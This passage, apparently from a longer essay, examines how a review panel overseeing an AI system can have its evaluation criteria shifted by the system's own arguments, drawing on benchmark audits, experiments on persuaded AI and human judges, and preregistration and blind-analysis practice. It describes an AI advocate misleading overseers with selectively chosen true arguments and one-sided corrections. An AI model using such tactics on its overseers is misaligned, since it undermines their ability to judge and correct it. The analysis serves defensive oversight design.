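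The faults in FrontierMath had probably also hidden how good the best models were. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems needed correction or removal. If correct answers to all 128 were marked wrong, someone who solved every problem would have scored about 57%. OpenAI had reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which would be close to that maximum. However, some of the rise on Tier 4 may have come from Epoch removing 7 of its 50 problems, compared with 5 of the 300 in the other tiers. If the removed problems were unusually hard, Tier 4 became easier.

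FrontierMath also shows how much the starting estimate matters. Suppose that in April a model had produced a convincing case against one of the answer keys. Using the same rates of 90% and 60% as before, someone who trusted the 1-in-20 estimate would have put the chance of a fault at 7%. With a starting estimate of 42%, the chance is 52%, and it rises to 93% if the case also passes the check. People who are rightly wary of persuasive advocates can still be far too confident in their own criteria.

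### True arguments that mislead

An advocate can cause drift without saying anything false. Suppose the AI system knows of 30 earlier methods that failed on a second family of models. In 26 cases the original result was accidental, and in the other four it was real. The system describes only those four, in detail. The panel can verify that every statement is true. The cases are also new to the panel, so the argument passes the new-information test. But the panel concludes that failure on a second family usually means little, although the original result was accidental in 87% of the cases.

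The panel can guard against this by choosing the cases itself. If it asks for all 30, or draws some at random, the argument fails. Checking the advocate's four examples more carefully would not help, because there is nothing wrong with them.

Selection may also explain how an advocate could have a convincing case against as many as 60% of sound criteria. Suppose it can try nine separate lines of attack, each with a 10% chance of producing a true and convincing point against a given sound criterion. The chance that at least one of them works is

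1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

The advocate tried nine arguments, dropped eight, and presented the panel with only the one that worked. The panel would judge that argument differently if it knew about the other eight.

A series of small changes can mislead in a similar way, even if every one of them is a real correction. Imagine the panel scores plans out of 100, and its scoring rules contain ten faults worth one point each. Five hurt the AI system's plans and five help them, so they cancel out. The system then points out only the five that hurt it. The panel confirms each one and fixes all five, which leaves the system's scores five points too high.

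Each change passes the reversal test, since the panel would have fixed that fault for anyone. The other tests also apply to one change at a time, so they don't help either. The problem shows up when the five changes are considered together. If faults ran equally in both directions and the panel came across them at random, five corrections in a row would all favour the system only about 3% of the time. The remedy is to keep the five corrections and look for the faults that the advocate had no reason to mention.

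### Checking only the failures

Benchmark audits often have this flaw because people suspect the answer key when a strong model gets a question wrong, but have little reason to check it when the model gets one right.

Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions and that 10 of them have wrong keys. A model truly gets 70 questions right, but its answers fall out like this:

| Answer key | Model's answer | Mark | Questions |
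|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Right | 63 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong, but the same as the key | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, and different from the key | Wrong | 2 |

The official score of 64 counts 63 right answers and one wrong answer that the key accepted. An auditor who checks only the 36 failures finds the seven right answers that the key rejected and raises the score to 71. Checking the passes as well would also remove the wrong answer, giving the true score of 70.

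More generally, let *T* be the true number of right answers, *a* the number of right answers marked wrong, and *b* the number of wrong answers marked right. The official score is *T* − *a* + *b*, the one-sided audit gives *T* + *b*, and the full audit gives *T*. In the example, the one-sided audit still cuts the error from six points to one. It increases the error when *a* is above zero but less than 2*b*. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the official score is one point too low, and the one-sided audit makes it two points too high.

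*HLE-Verified* gives a rough idea of how large *b* might be in practice. Before the repairs, the seven models had received credit on between 8% and 20% of the questions whose wording or answer later changed. Some of those credited answers were surely right, since a badly worded question can still have the right key. But others must have been wrong answers that matched a wrong key, and an audit of only the failures would have missed them all.

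Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited four physics benchmarks in this way in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. To save their experts' time, they checked only the 250 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. The model was at fault on 12 of them. In 143 cases the question or its answer was defective, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, often because the model had written the same formula in a different form. A complaint from a strong model that keeps failing a question should evidently get a higher starting figure than 10%.

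The audit dropped the defective questions from these four benchmarks instead of repairing them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, this removed 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model averaged about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the percentage rose because the total shrank. The higher score may still be fair because, as Ansari and colleagues point out, the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly. But the audit left alone the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed, so any defective ones among them still counted in its favour.

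Auditing only one model's failures can also bias a comparison between models. On PHYBench, one of the four benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models before the audit and first after it, 0.3 percentage points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new grading method probably explains much of that jump, and a 0.3-point lead means little on 87 questions. Still, checking all three models' failures and successes would have been the fairest way to compare them.

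One-sided review can't explain most of the rise in scores, though. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter physics problems, the experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done on them. They repaired 29 and removed one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The corrections in *TheoPhysEval* also began with answers that seemed wrong. If GPT-6 Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check again. This is unlikely to have happened often, because most of the answers are long numbers that would be hard to match by chance, though both could have made the same error in the working. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and widened the key to accept the choices they had seen in the models' answers. That was fair to the models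 they tested, but a later model could still fail by making a different, equally reasonable choice.

An earlier repair to FrontierMath was selective in another way. In January 2026, Epoch found a wording mistake in one Tier 4 problem. It gave the corrected problem only to models that had already scored above 10% on that tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Whether a model was retested therefore depended on the scores that the correction was supposed to fix, although weaker models probably wouldn't have solved the problem anyway and rerunning every model costs money.

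Auditing every answer may take too long, especially when each question takes an expert several hours. A faster method is to check all the failures and a random sample of the passes. Suppose a model passes 2,000 questions and the auditors check 200 of those passes. If they find four wrong answers that matched a wrong key, they can estimate that there are about 40 among the 2,000 and subtract 40 from the score. If the auditors don't know which answers passed, they also have less reason to look for excuses for the failures.

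## What experiments show about judges who hear arguments

The panel needs to know how readily arguments move mistaken judges compared with correct ones. Several experiments bear on this, though most measure verdicts rather than criteria. Their results are easier to interpret if we know roughly how much judges change their minds without hearing an argument, since an advocate isn't responsible for changes that would have happened anyway.

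### Scoring the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* measured this movement with an *anchor item*, an unchanged case that judges score repeatedly. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University each rated seven research ideas in their own field, and typically rated a second set of seven about three weeks later. An AI system had produced six of the ideas in each set. The seventh, the anchor item, came from a recent published paper and was the same both times, though nobody had told the participants they would see it again. They gave every idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and separate scores for eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

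The overall score for the anchor had a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice and a value near 0 would mean that the first score did not help predict the second. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's score could easily have been noise. The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift.

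Suppose a panel member gives a plan 5 out of 10, hears the AI system's argument, and then gives it 7. Many of these researchers changed their scores by that much without hearing any argument, so one member's changed score is weak evidence that the argument had any effect, good or bad.

The study also estimated how much each of the eight qualities counted towards the overall score, and found no significant change in these weights between the rounds, even though the participants' scores changed. With only 63 participants, the study could have missed small changes in the weights, and nobody tried to persuade the participants to change them. Still, few experiments measure changes in scores and weights separately, and this one suggests that a changed score is weak evidence of a changed criterion.

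### Correcting for drift

After the first round, the experimenters tuned an AI evaluator to the participants' scores and had it pick the AI ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, which looks like an improvement. But the participants might simply have become more generous. The study used the anchor to correct for this, in a calculation that amounts to four steps:

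1. For each participant, find the change in the average score of the AI ideas between rounds.
2. Find the change in the same participant's score for the anchor. The anchor itself didn't change, so this difference comes from the participant.
3. Subtract the anchor's change from the AI ideas' change.
4. Average the results over all participants.

The AI ideas had gained 0.29 points and the anchor 0.44, so the corrected change was about −0.15. The apparent gain had vanished.

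The new ideas may still have been better, because the confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original 0.29. Each participant had only one anchor, so any noise in its two scores became noise in the correction. The participants may also have liked the anchor more the second time because it was familiar. In that case the correction subtracted too much, at least for ideas they were seeing for the first time.

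A panel could use the same method on itself by rescoring a few old plans after it hears the AI system's argument. If those scores rise too, the panel has probably become more lenient in general. It should choose plans that the old and new criteria treat alike, such as plans that passed both the test on a second family of models and the repeated runs. Otherwise a justified change of criterion would look like drift. Rescoring several plans is better than rescoring one because the noise in their scores partly averages out.

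### Nine AI judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured what happens when someone does push back. Nine AI models gave verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether an AI system's answer was safe, whether a text was toxic, or whether a person or an AI system had written it. Each judge then faced up to ten turns of pressure towards the opposite verdict, whether or not its first verdict was right. The pressure came in six forms:

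| Pressure | Yes-or-no verdicts changed after one turn | After ten turns | Five-point ratings changed after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", with no argument | 14.0% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| An argument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Arguments credited to three independent reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| All of the above, in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
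| Another AI model that adapts to the judge's replies | 30.5% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The expert and the reviewers were invented. Ratings usually had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

The judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the experimenters applied no pressure and only repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters, or swapped the order of two arguments. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the changes in the table.

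The top two rows are worrying for anyone who hopes that judges respond to reasons. After one turn, a counterargument had changed more verdicts than "Are you sure?", but after ten turns it had changed slightly fewer. A judge that gives up its verdict after hearing only "Are you sure?" has, at best, found a mistake by itself. The invented reviewers had more effect than the invented expert, but they also supplied three arguments instead of one, so the number of reviewers may not fully explain the difference.

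According to the study's summary, scripted pressure changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and the adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%. The second range is higher than the figures in the table because it counts a verdict as changed if any of the three models used as the persuader succeeded.

A judge's consistency when nobody argues with it is a poor guide to whether it will withstand argument. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine judges without pressure, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Initial disagreement among the judges was a better warning sign, since the verdicts that divided them most were also the most likely to change later. A panel could therefore vote before hearing an advocate to learn where it is most open to persuasion. Newer models may behave differently.

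### Which changes were for the worse

Five of the six datasets had known answers, so the study could classify changes on them as *corrective* (towards the right answer) or *corrupting* (away from it). 56% to 63% of the changes were corrupting under scripted pressure, and 70% were under the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the judges' tendency to give in consistently outweighs any accurate reassessment.

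More than half of the changes were from right to wrong, so accuracy fell. But this doesn't mean that the judges gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. If a judge starts out 80% right and changes verdicts at random, about 80% of its changes will be from right to wrong, because most of its verdicts were right to begin with. If only 60% of that judge's changes were from right to wrong, it would be doing considerably better than random.

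Let *p* be the share of first verdicts that are right, *r* the share of right verdicts that the judge abandons, and *w* the share of wrong ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, the corrupting share of all changes is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If the judge abandons right and wrong verdicts equally often, *r* equals *w*, and the corrupting share is just *p*. The table below shows three judges who each give 100 verdicts and change 30 of them, 18 for the worse and 12 for the better:

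| Right at the start | Right verdicts abandoned | Wrong verdicts abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 44 |
| 60 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 54 |
| 80 | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 74 |

Each of the three judges loses six right verdicts, and 60% of each judge's changes turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Yet the judge that starts with 50 right verdicts is worse than random at telling good arguments from bad ones, while the judge that starts with 80 is fairly good at it. The better judge still loses more right verdicts than it gains because it starts with few mistakes to correct and many right verdicts to lose.

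It is unclear which of them the nine AI judges resemble, because *Jagged Judges* doesn't report how accurate the judges' first verdicts were. It mentions 60%, but only in a made-up example with five items.

The results allow a rough estimate of how accurate the first verdicts were. On the tasks with known answers, at least one adaptive persuader changed about 75% of the verdicts. If 30% of those changes corrected a wrong verdict and 70% overturned a right one, then at least 23% of the first verdicts were wrong (0.75 × 0.30) and at least 53% were right (0.75 × 0.70). The starting accuracy was therefore between about 53% and 77%, assuming that the 70% figure applies to changes counted in this way.

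Pressure made these judges less accurate overall, but that range is too wide to show whether they were bad at recognising a good argument. We assume that 60% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were from right to wrong. If the judges started at 77% accuracy, they abandoned wrong verdicts about twice as readily as right ones. If they started at 53%, they abandoned right verdicts about a third more readily than wrong ones.

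The choice of cases also affects the results, and the experimenters picked borderline cases for most of the tasks. When they repeated one task on an ordinary sample, which had easier cases, scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of the verdicts instead of 18% to 29%. But the adaptive persuader, which answered what the judges said, changed about 70% on both samples. This check covered a single dataset, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

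Borderline cases are also the ones where the official answer is most likely to be wrong. In one of the safety datasets, the invented reviewers changed 26.6% of yes-or-no verdicts when the human annotators had been unanimous and 37.0% when they had been split. If most annotators got a case wrong, a judge that switched to the right answer would have been recorded as corrupted.

### People who hear one side or both

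The experiment by Carro and colleagues is easier to assess, because it gives both the starting accuracy and the direction of the changes. Its 507 participants were divided among five arrangements, including debate and consultancy. Each chose between two statements about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft or nuclear fusion, then read what Claude Opus 4.5 had to say for both statements or only one, and in these two arrangements chose again between the same statements. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

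| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The participants' low starting accuracy explains only about a quarter of their improvement after debate. The concern here is the opposite of the one about the AI judges. The participants started below 50%, so they had more wrong answers than right ones and would have gained even by changing answers at random. If the 23 who changed their answers had been a random selection, about 9.5 would have moved from right to wrong and 13.5 from wrong to right, for a net gain of four right answers, compared with the actual gain of 15.

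The consultancy results show that starting below chance doesn't guarantee a gain. The participants as a group started at 51% correct, where random changes make almost no difference. But 32 of them held a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft, and only 12 of these 32 (37.5%) started with the right answer. Thirteen of the 32 changed their answers. Random changes would have added about three right answers, but the 32 ended with 11, one fewer than before.

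The debate participants with a *true* general belief started at 62%, where random changes would have lowered that figure, and rose to 70%. Both groups are small, and neither result would mean much alone, but together they make it less likely that debate only appeared to help because of the low starting point.

Participants abandoned 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones, which is better evidence for debate than their final accuracy. They got 53 of 92 questions right, and someone tossing a coin could easily do as well.

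After consultancy, judges abandoned 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones, so whether they had been right made practically no difference to whether they changed their minds. This is what one would expect if they mostly went along with the consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. If arguments about criteria had the same effects, a panel that saw a 10% chance that its criterion was faulty should still put that chance at only about 9% after a consultant persuaded it to abandon the criterion, compared with 27% after a debate did.

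The panel heard only the case against its fourth criterion, so its situation is much closer to consultancy than to debate. Its members would probably not notice the difference, because consultancy also raised participants' average confidence, from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised it only from 58 to 68, although it was debate that made them more accurate.

Group discussion after a debate didn't improve accuracy. In another arrangement, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

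Counting separate votes looked more promising. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into threes, without letting the people talk, and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when confident votes got more weight. Group accuracy isn't directly comparable with individual accuracy, but these results give a panel some reason to record each member's vote before discussion begins.

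Discussion also caused problems for AI judges. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to switch as one in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who were wrong. Discussion did improve panels of seven that mixed models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%. So adding copies of the same judge is a poor defence against a persuasive advocate, since whatever misleads one copy may well mislead the rest.

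### One criterion, two opposite uses

All of these judges chose answers to a fixed question, and nobody asked them to change what counted as a good answer. The hiring experiments by Uhlmann and Cohen once seemed to provide evidence about changing criteria, because the bias towards the male applicant disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender. But the larger replication found no such bias overall, so the experiments are now weak evidence that committing first removes it.

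*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) provides better evidence, from literary criticism. The study took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had AI models write rival versions. Human and AI judges then decided which of two passages better matched a given style. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

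The labels influenced both human and AI judges. In the first experiment, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 61.5% when the label credited it to a human. For 13 AI judges, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%, a shift two and a half times as large.

A second experiment examined the criteria behind the choices. Fourteen AI models judged passages under both correct and swapped labels and wrote a short reason each time. This produced 5,846 pairs of reasons in which the same judge discussed the same two passages under different labels. Haverals and Martin had three language models identify which of six criteria each reason used and which passage it favoured.

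In 1,204 pairs, the judge cited adherence to the style's formal rules under both the correct and the swapped labels. In 30.1% of those pairs, this criterion favoured one passage under the correct labels and the other after the swap. Judgments of vocabulary and fit with the genre reversed about as often, while judgments of originality reversed in 13.1% of cases and those of clarity in 9.0%. AI judges vary a little from one run to the next, so some reversals would have happened without the swap, but random reversals should favour each label about equally. Between 85% and 97% of the reversals, depending on the criterion, favoured whichever passage was labelled human.

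One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text written without a certain letter, here *e*. The human version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when they knew its source, and in 23 of 36 when they thought a human had written it. One judge, GPT-4o Mini, defended the passage by saying that it left out the letter *e*. Human judges, by contrast, chose the faulty passage less often when its label credited a human, although only about 30 people saw each version.

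The judges in these experiments changed their view of which passage met a criterion, but none of them revised the criterion itself. Even with a rule as precise as a ban on one letter, someone has to count the letters to prevent such changes.

The written reasons may not show how the AI judges decided. The judges chose first and explained afterwards, so they may have let the label decide and then looked for a criterion to justify the result. At least one criterion switched sides in 96% of the pairs where the choice changed, compared with about 1% where it stayed the same, as one would expect if the judges wrote their reasons to fit their choices. The human participants gave no reasons, so we don't know whether their criteria switched sides too. These results concern labels rather than arguments, but if a label alone can change both a choice and the criteria cited for it, it is risky to accept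 a panel's statement that it applied a criterion as proof that the criterion decided the case.

### Refusing a change that is warranted

Judges can also go wrong by not changing their minds. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 39 of the 92 people who read a debate ended up with the wrong answer. The debate had misled only four of them. The other 35 had started with the wrong answer and kept it, even after reading three rounds of argument for the right one.

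Letting judges investigate may not solve this problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated which of two answers was right. They then read an answer written by GPT-4, which they could check online, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

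After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even though they had had the chance to discover the mistakes. The guidance made no overall difference. The increase in confidence was partly confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and partly deference to the AI system, which was the source of the belief.

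Deference can also make oversight look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an AI model beat both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and each additional turn of conversation was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the conversation itself may have done no harm. But the pattern is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy produces good scores as long as the model is usually right, even if nobody has learned to spot its errors.

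In a further experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score. Reading both sides may have raised their accuracy to about what it would have been if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

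These results complicate the advice to check an advocate's argument independently. Suppose a member of the panel spends a week investigating why the training method failed on the second family of models, starting from the AI system's explanation. The member may come back more convinced of that explanation whether or not it is true. A member who started out believing that the fourth criterion was sound could likewise end the week more convinced of that. A check that started from the failed runs, rather than from either account of them, would be more informative.

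## Recording a change of criteria

A panel that can't be sure why it changed its mind can still record what it changed, so that people who never heard the AI system argue can check the change later. Scientists who preregister their studies have plenty of practice at this. They file a dated plan in a public registry that states what they will measure, whose data they will exclude and how they will analyse the rest. A *deviation* is any difference between that plan and what they report. A deviation is also a revision if it changes what counts as success after they have seen the data.

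Supporters of preregistration don't expect everyone to follow their plan exactly. *Preregistration plan not prison*, from the Center for Open Science, gives the example of a study that ends up with fewer participants than planned. This is often harmless if the researchers tried hard to recruit more people and didn't stop because they had peeked at the results. But readers can judge that only if the researchers report what happened.

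### How often researchers say what they changed

Often they don't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked articles that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because it lacked basic details such as a sample size. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely. The authors of one study disclosed every deviation, and the authors of the remaining 24 left at least one not fully disclosed. The most common deviations were these:

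| Part of the plan | Studies with every deviation disclosed | Studies with an undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Researchers were fairly open about sample size. One team explained that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it had recruited one by mistake. Researchers were much less open about whom they had excluded and how they had analysed the data, although those choices can easily alter a result. Many of the deviations were probably innocent, since the count includes typing errors and unplanned analyses. But Claesen and colleagues may have missed some deviations, because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague.

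They also changed their own criteria partway through. They began by comparing eight aspects of each study but dropped two because they had interpreted them inconsistently, and they reported this in the article.

Later studies found a similar problem in other fields. *Five recommendations for researchers preregistering their studies*, by Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues, reports that 65% of the articles in a review of gambling research deviated from their plans without declaring it. But the full review, *Preregistration specificity and adherence* (2024), found that researchers increasingly kept to their plans between 2017 and 2020. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, or 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change, which is still a higher share than the three of 27 studies in *Psychological Science*.

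Fear may explain why some changes go unreported. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that deviating from a plan would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered one said this had happened to them. A company that wants honest records from its panels should therefore avoid treating every recorded change as an admission of wrongdoing.

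Preregistrations can help readers tell which choices researchers made in advance, even when the researchers don't report their deviations. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) compares a paper on how pledges reduce dishonesty with its preregistrations and points out that they don't match.

It is less clear whether preregistration prevents biased changes. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They looked for signs of *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If preregistration reduced p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects, but there was no clear difference in either. However, the preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging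 about 960 participants against 537. Studies with larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives.

### Severity and validity

Some deviations improve a study. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) recommends judging each deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion.

*Severity* is a test's capacity to expose a false claim. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote about severe tests, but Lakens follows a later definition by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Mayo (2024), in *Preregistration, promises and pitfalls, continued v2*, describes a researcher who finds no benefit in a drug trial and then searches the data by characteristics such as age, sex and employment until some group of treated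 patients does better than the untreated ones. The data do show a difference in that group, but such a search would probably find one even if the drug did nothing, so the claim that the drug helps that group has not passed a severe test.

A test is *valid* if its conclusion follows, which requires that the test measures the right thing and that its assumptions hold. A test can be severe but invalid. For example, a panel that rejected every plan would never accept an accidental result, but nobody could learn anything about the plans from its verdicts.

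Lakens gives five kinds of reason for deviating, which the table applies to the panel. In the last row, an *auxiliary hypothesis* is a background belief that a test relies on.

| Reason for deviating | Example | Effect on severity | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A power cut destroys half of the pilot's repeated runs | Falls, because there are fewer chances to expose an accident | Little change, if the lost runs were no different from the rest |
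| Error in the plan | The panel wrote 50% instead of 5% as the smallest effect that matters | Falls, because more plans can now pass | Rises, because the threshold now fits its purpose |
| Missing information | The panel never said how many models in the second family must show the effect | Falls if it picks an easy number after seeing the results, and rises if it picks a strict one | Depends on whether the number suits the purpose |
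| Violation of an untested assumption | The planned statistical test assumes that two sets of scores are equally spread out, and they aren't | Can rise, because the planned test might pass too many false claims | Rises if the panel uses a test without that assumption |
| False auxiliary hypothesis | The second family lacks a component that the training method needs | Falls, unless another test does the same job | Rises, because failure on that family was not a sign of an accident |

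The AI system's argument belongs in the last row. If it is true, the panel has a good reason to stop using that second family. But the panel has only the system's word for it, and replacing the test may make the evaluation less severe even if the new test is fairly good.

Suppose that 5% of accidental results would pass the test on a second family, and 20% would pass the repeated runs. The panel would expose 95% of accidental results with the old criterion and 80% with the new one. Now suppose that it uses the old criterion first, but switches to the new one whenever a plan fails and its advocate can point to good repeated runs. An accidental result then needs to pass only one of the two tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is

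1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%.

The panel would now catch only 76% of accidental results, fewer than with either criterion alone. If it required plans to pass both tests, only 1% of accidental results would get through (0.05 × 0.20), but more real effects would also fail.

This is why it matters under what circumstances the panel would have made the change. Nobody would have argued against the fourth criterion if the plan had passed it, so the panel would only have switched in the plan's favour. Mayo calls such problems *biasing selection effects*. Her definition, which she repeats in Mayo (2025), covers how someone specifies "a test criterion" as well as how they select data or hypotheses.

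### What to write down

Psychologists have designed tables for reporting deviations. In a typical table, researchers give each deviation its own row, where they quote the original plan, describe what they did instead, and choose the type of change and the reason for it from a list. They also state how the change affects the interpretation of the results. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* offers an online form for the same purpose, which researchers can save and deposit in a public archive.

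The timing of a change needs particular care. Researchers might change a criterion before collecting data, during collection, after collection but before looking at the data, after looking but before running the planned analysis, or once they know the result. The risk of bias grows at each step. A date alone, as in "We changed the exclusion rule in March", doesn't tell the reader what the researchers had seen by then.

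A good table also includes decisions that the plan left open. If a hiring committee decides what counts as a "related field" after reading the applications, it has not departed from the wording of its criteria, but readers should still know when it decided. Recording such decisions makes it harder to present a revision as an interpretation.

Researchers usually fill in these tables at the end, when they may have forgotten what they knew at each stage. Goos proposes in *Multi-Stage Registration* (2025) that they keep a record as they go. They would divide a study into stages, such as collecting the data, cleaning it and testing the hypothesis. Before each stage they would register an updated plan, and after it note every deviation in a public logbook. Goos suggests using Git, a program that keeps dated copies of every version of a file.

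His example is a researcher who plans to study 100 people, recruits 40 more and removes four whose data are invalid. If the researcher logs both changes before running the main analysis, that analysis can still count as a test of the hypothesis. If the researcher adds another analysis after seeing the main result, the report has to label it exploratory.

Goos's rule is that researchers must not know enough when they register the final version of a test to predict its outcome reliably. The panel would break this rule, because it knew that the plan had succeeded in every repeated run and so could be certain that the plan would pass the new criterion. The new criterion might be a good idea, but by Goos's standard it hasn't tested the plan.

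Goos admits that there is little or no evidence yet that multi-stage registration works. He also trusts Git too much, since it lets users rewrite old versions and their dates. An outside archive that keeps its own copies would be safer. Even then, someone could look at the results before writing the log entry.

### Reporting both results

Reporting the result with and without a change is the simplest way to show what the change did. In one of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed a particular check, but they also excluded four more people who had clearly not followed the instructions. They disclosed this and added that including those four would not have changed any of the results.

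The plan fails under the panel's old criterion and passes under the new one. Reporting both results doesn't settle whether the panel should give the plan computing time, but it lets anyone reading the report see that the decision depends entirely on the change of criterion.

If the panel changed several criteria, reporting only the results under all the old criteria and all the new ones may not be enough. Three changes, for example, allow eight combinations of old and new criteria. Reporting only two of these could make the changes look equally important when one made the plan pass and the other two made no difference. The panel should at least reverse each change separately and report the results.

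This method depends on having the evidence that the old criterion requires. If the AI system had persuaded the panel to drop the second family before anyone had run the test, the panel could not say how the plan would have done under the old criterion. So there is a good case for running the old test anyway, if it doesn't take too much time or money.

### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

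Physicists often avoid the need for such comparisons by hiding the answer from themselves. In a *blind analysis*, a team decides how to select and analyse its data before it looks at the result. Some teams hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear. Others shift every measurement by a secret amount. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle, two people outside the team set the frequency of a clock and kept it secret until the analysis was ready.

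An advantage of blinding over an ordinary plan is that the physicists can look at much of their data and improve their method as often as they like, because they don't know which changes would give them the answer they want. A panel could use blinding by deciding how to detect accidental results while someone else keeps the plan's results hidden. It would have to decide this before hearing the AI system's argument, which reveals the results.

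Physicists who find an error after they have revealed the result normally correct it and report that they did so after unblinding. In 2011, the team behind XENON100, a dark-matter detector in Italy, unblinded its data and found that some of the candidate events were electronic noise. The team added a rule to remove them, disclosed when it had done so, and reported the three candidates that remained.

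The OPERA experiment shows why forbidding such corrections would be foolish. Its team also worked blind, and in 2011 it announced that neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. It later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate. After it corrected for both, the neutrinos no longer appeared faster than light. Mayo mentions the search for the cause of this anomaly as a case where trying repeatedly is good science.

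The correction is convincing because measuring the delay in the cable doesn't depend on how fast neutrinos travel. Still, the physicists kept looking for errors because the result was so hard to believe. If the same faults had produced a believable speed, the physicists might never have found them, just as benchmark auditors miss wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. Other experiments in the same laboratory supported the correction, since they also measured the neutrinos' speed and found nothing faster than light.

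### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that preregistration loses its main advantage once researchers may deviate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If there is no real effect, a statistical test at the usual 5% level will still report one 5% of the time.
2. Someone who runs several such tests and announces an effect if *any* of them is positive will be wrong more often. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three tests.
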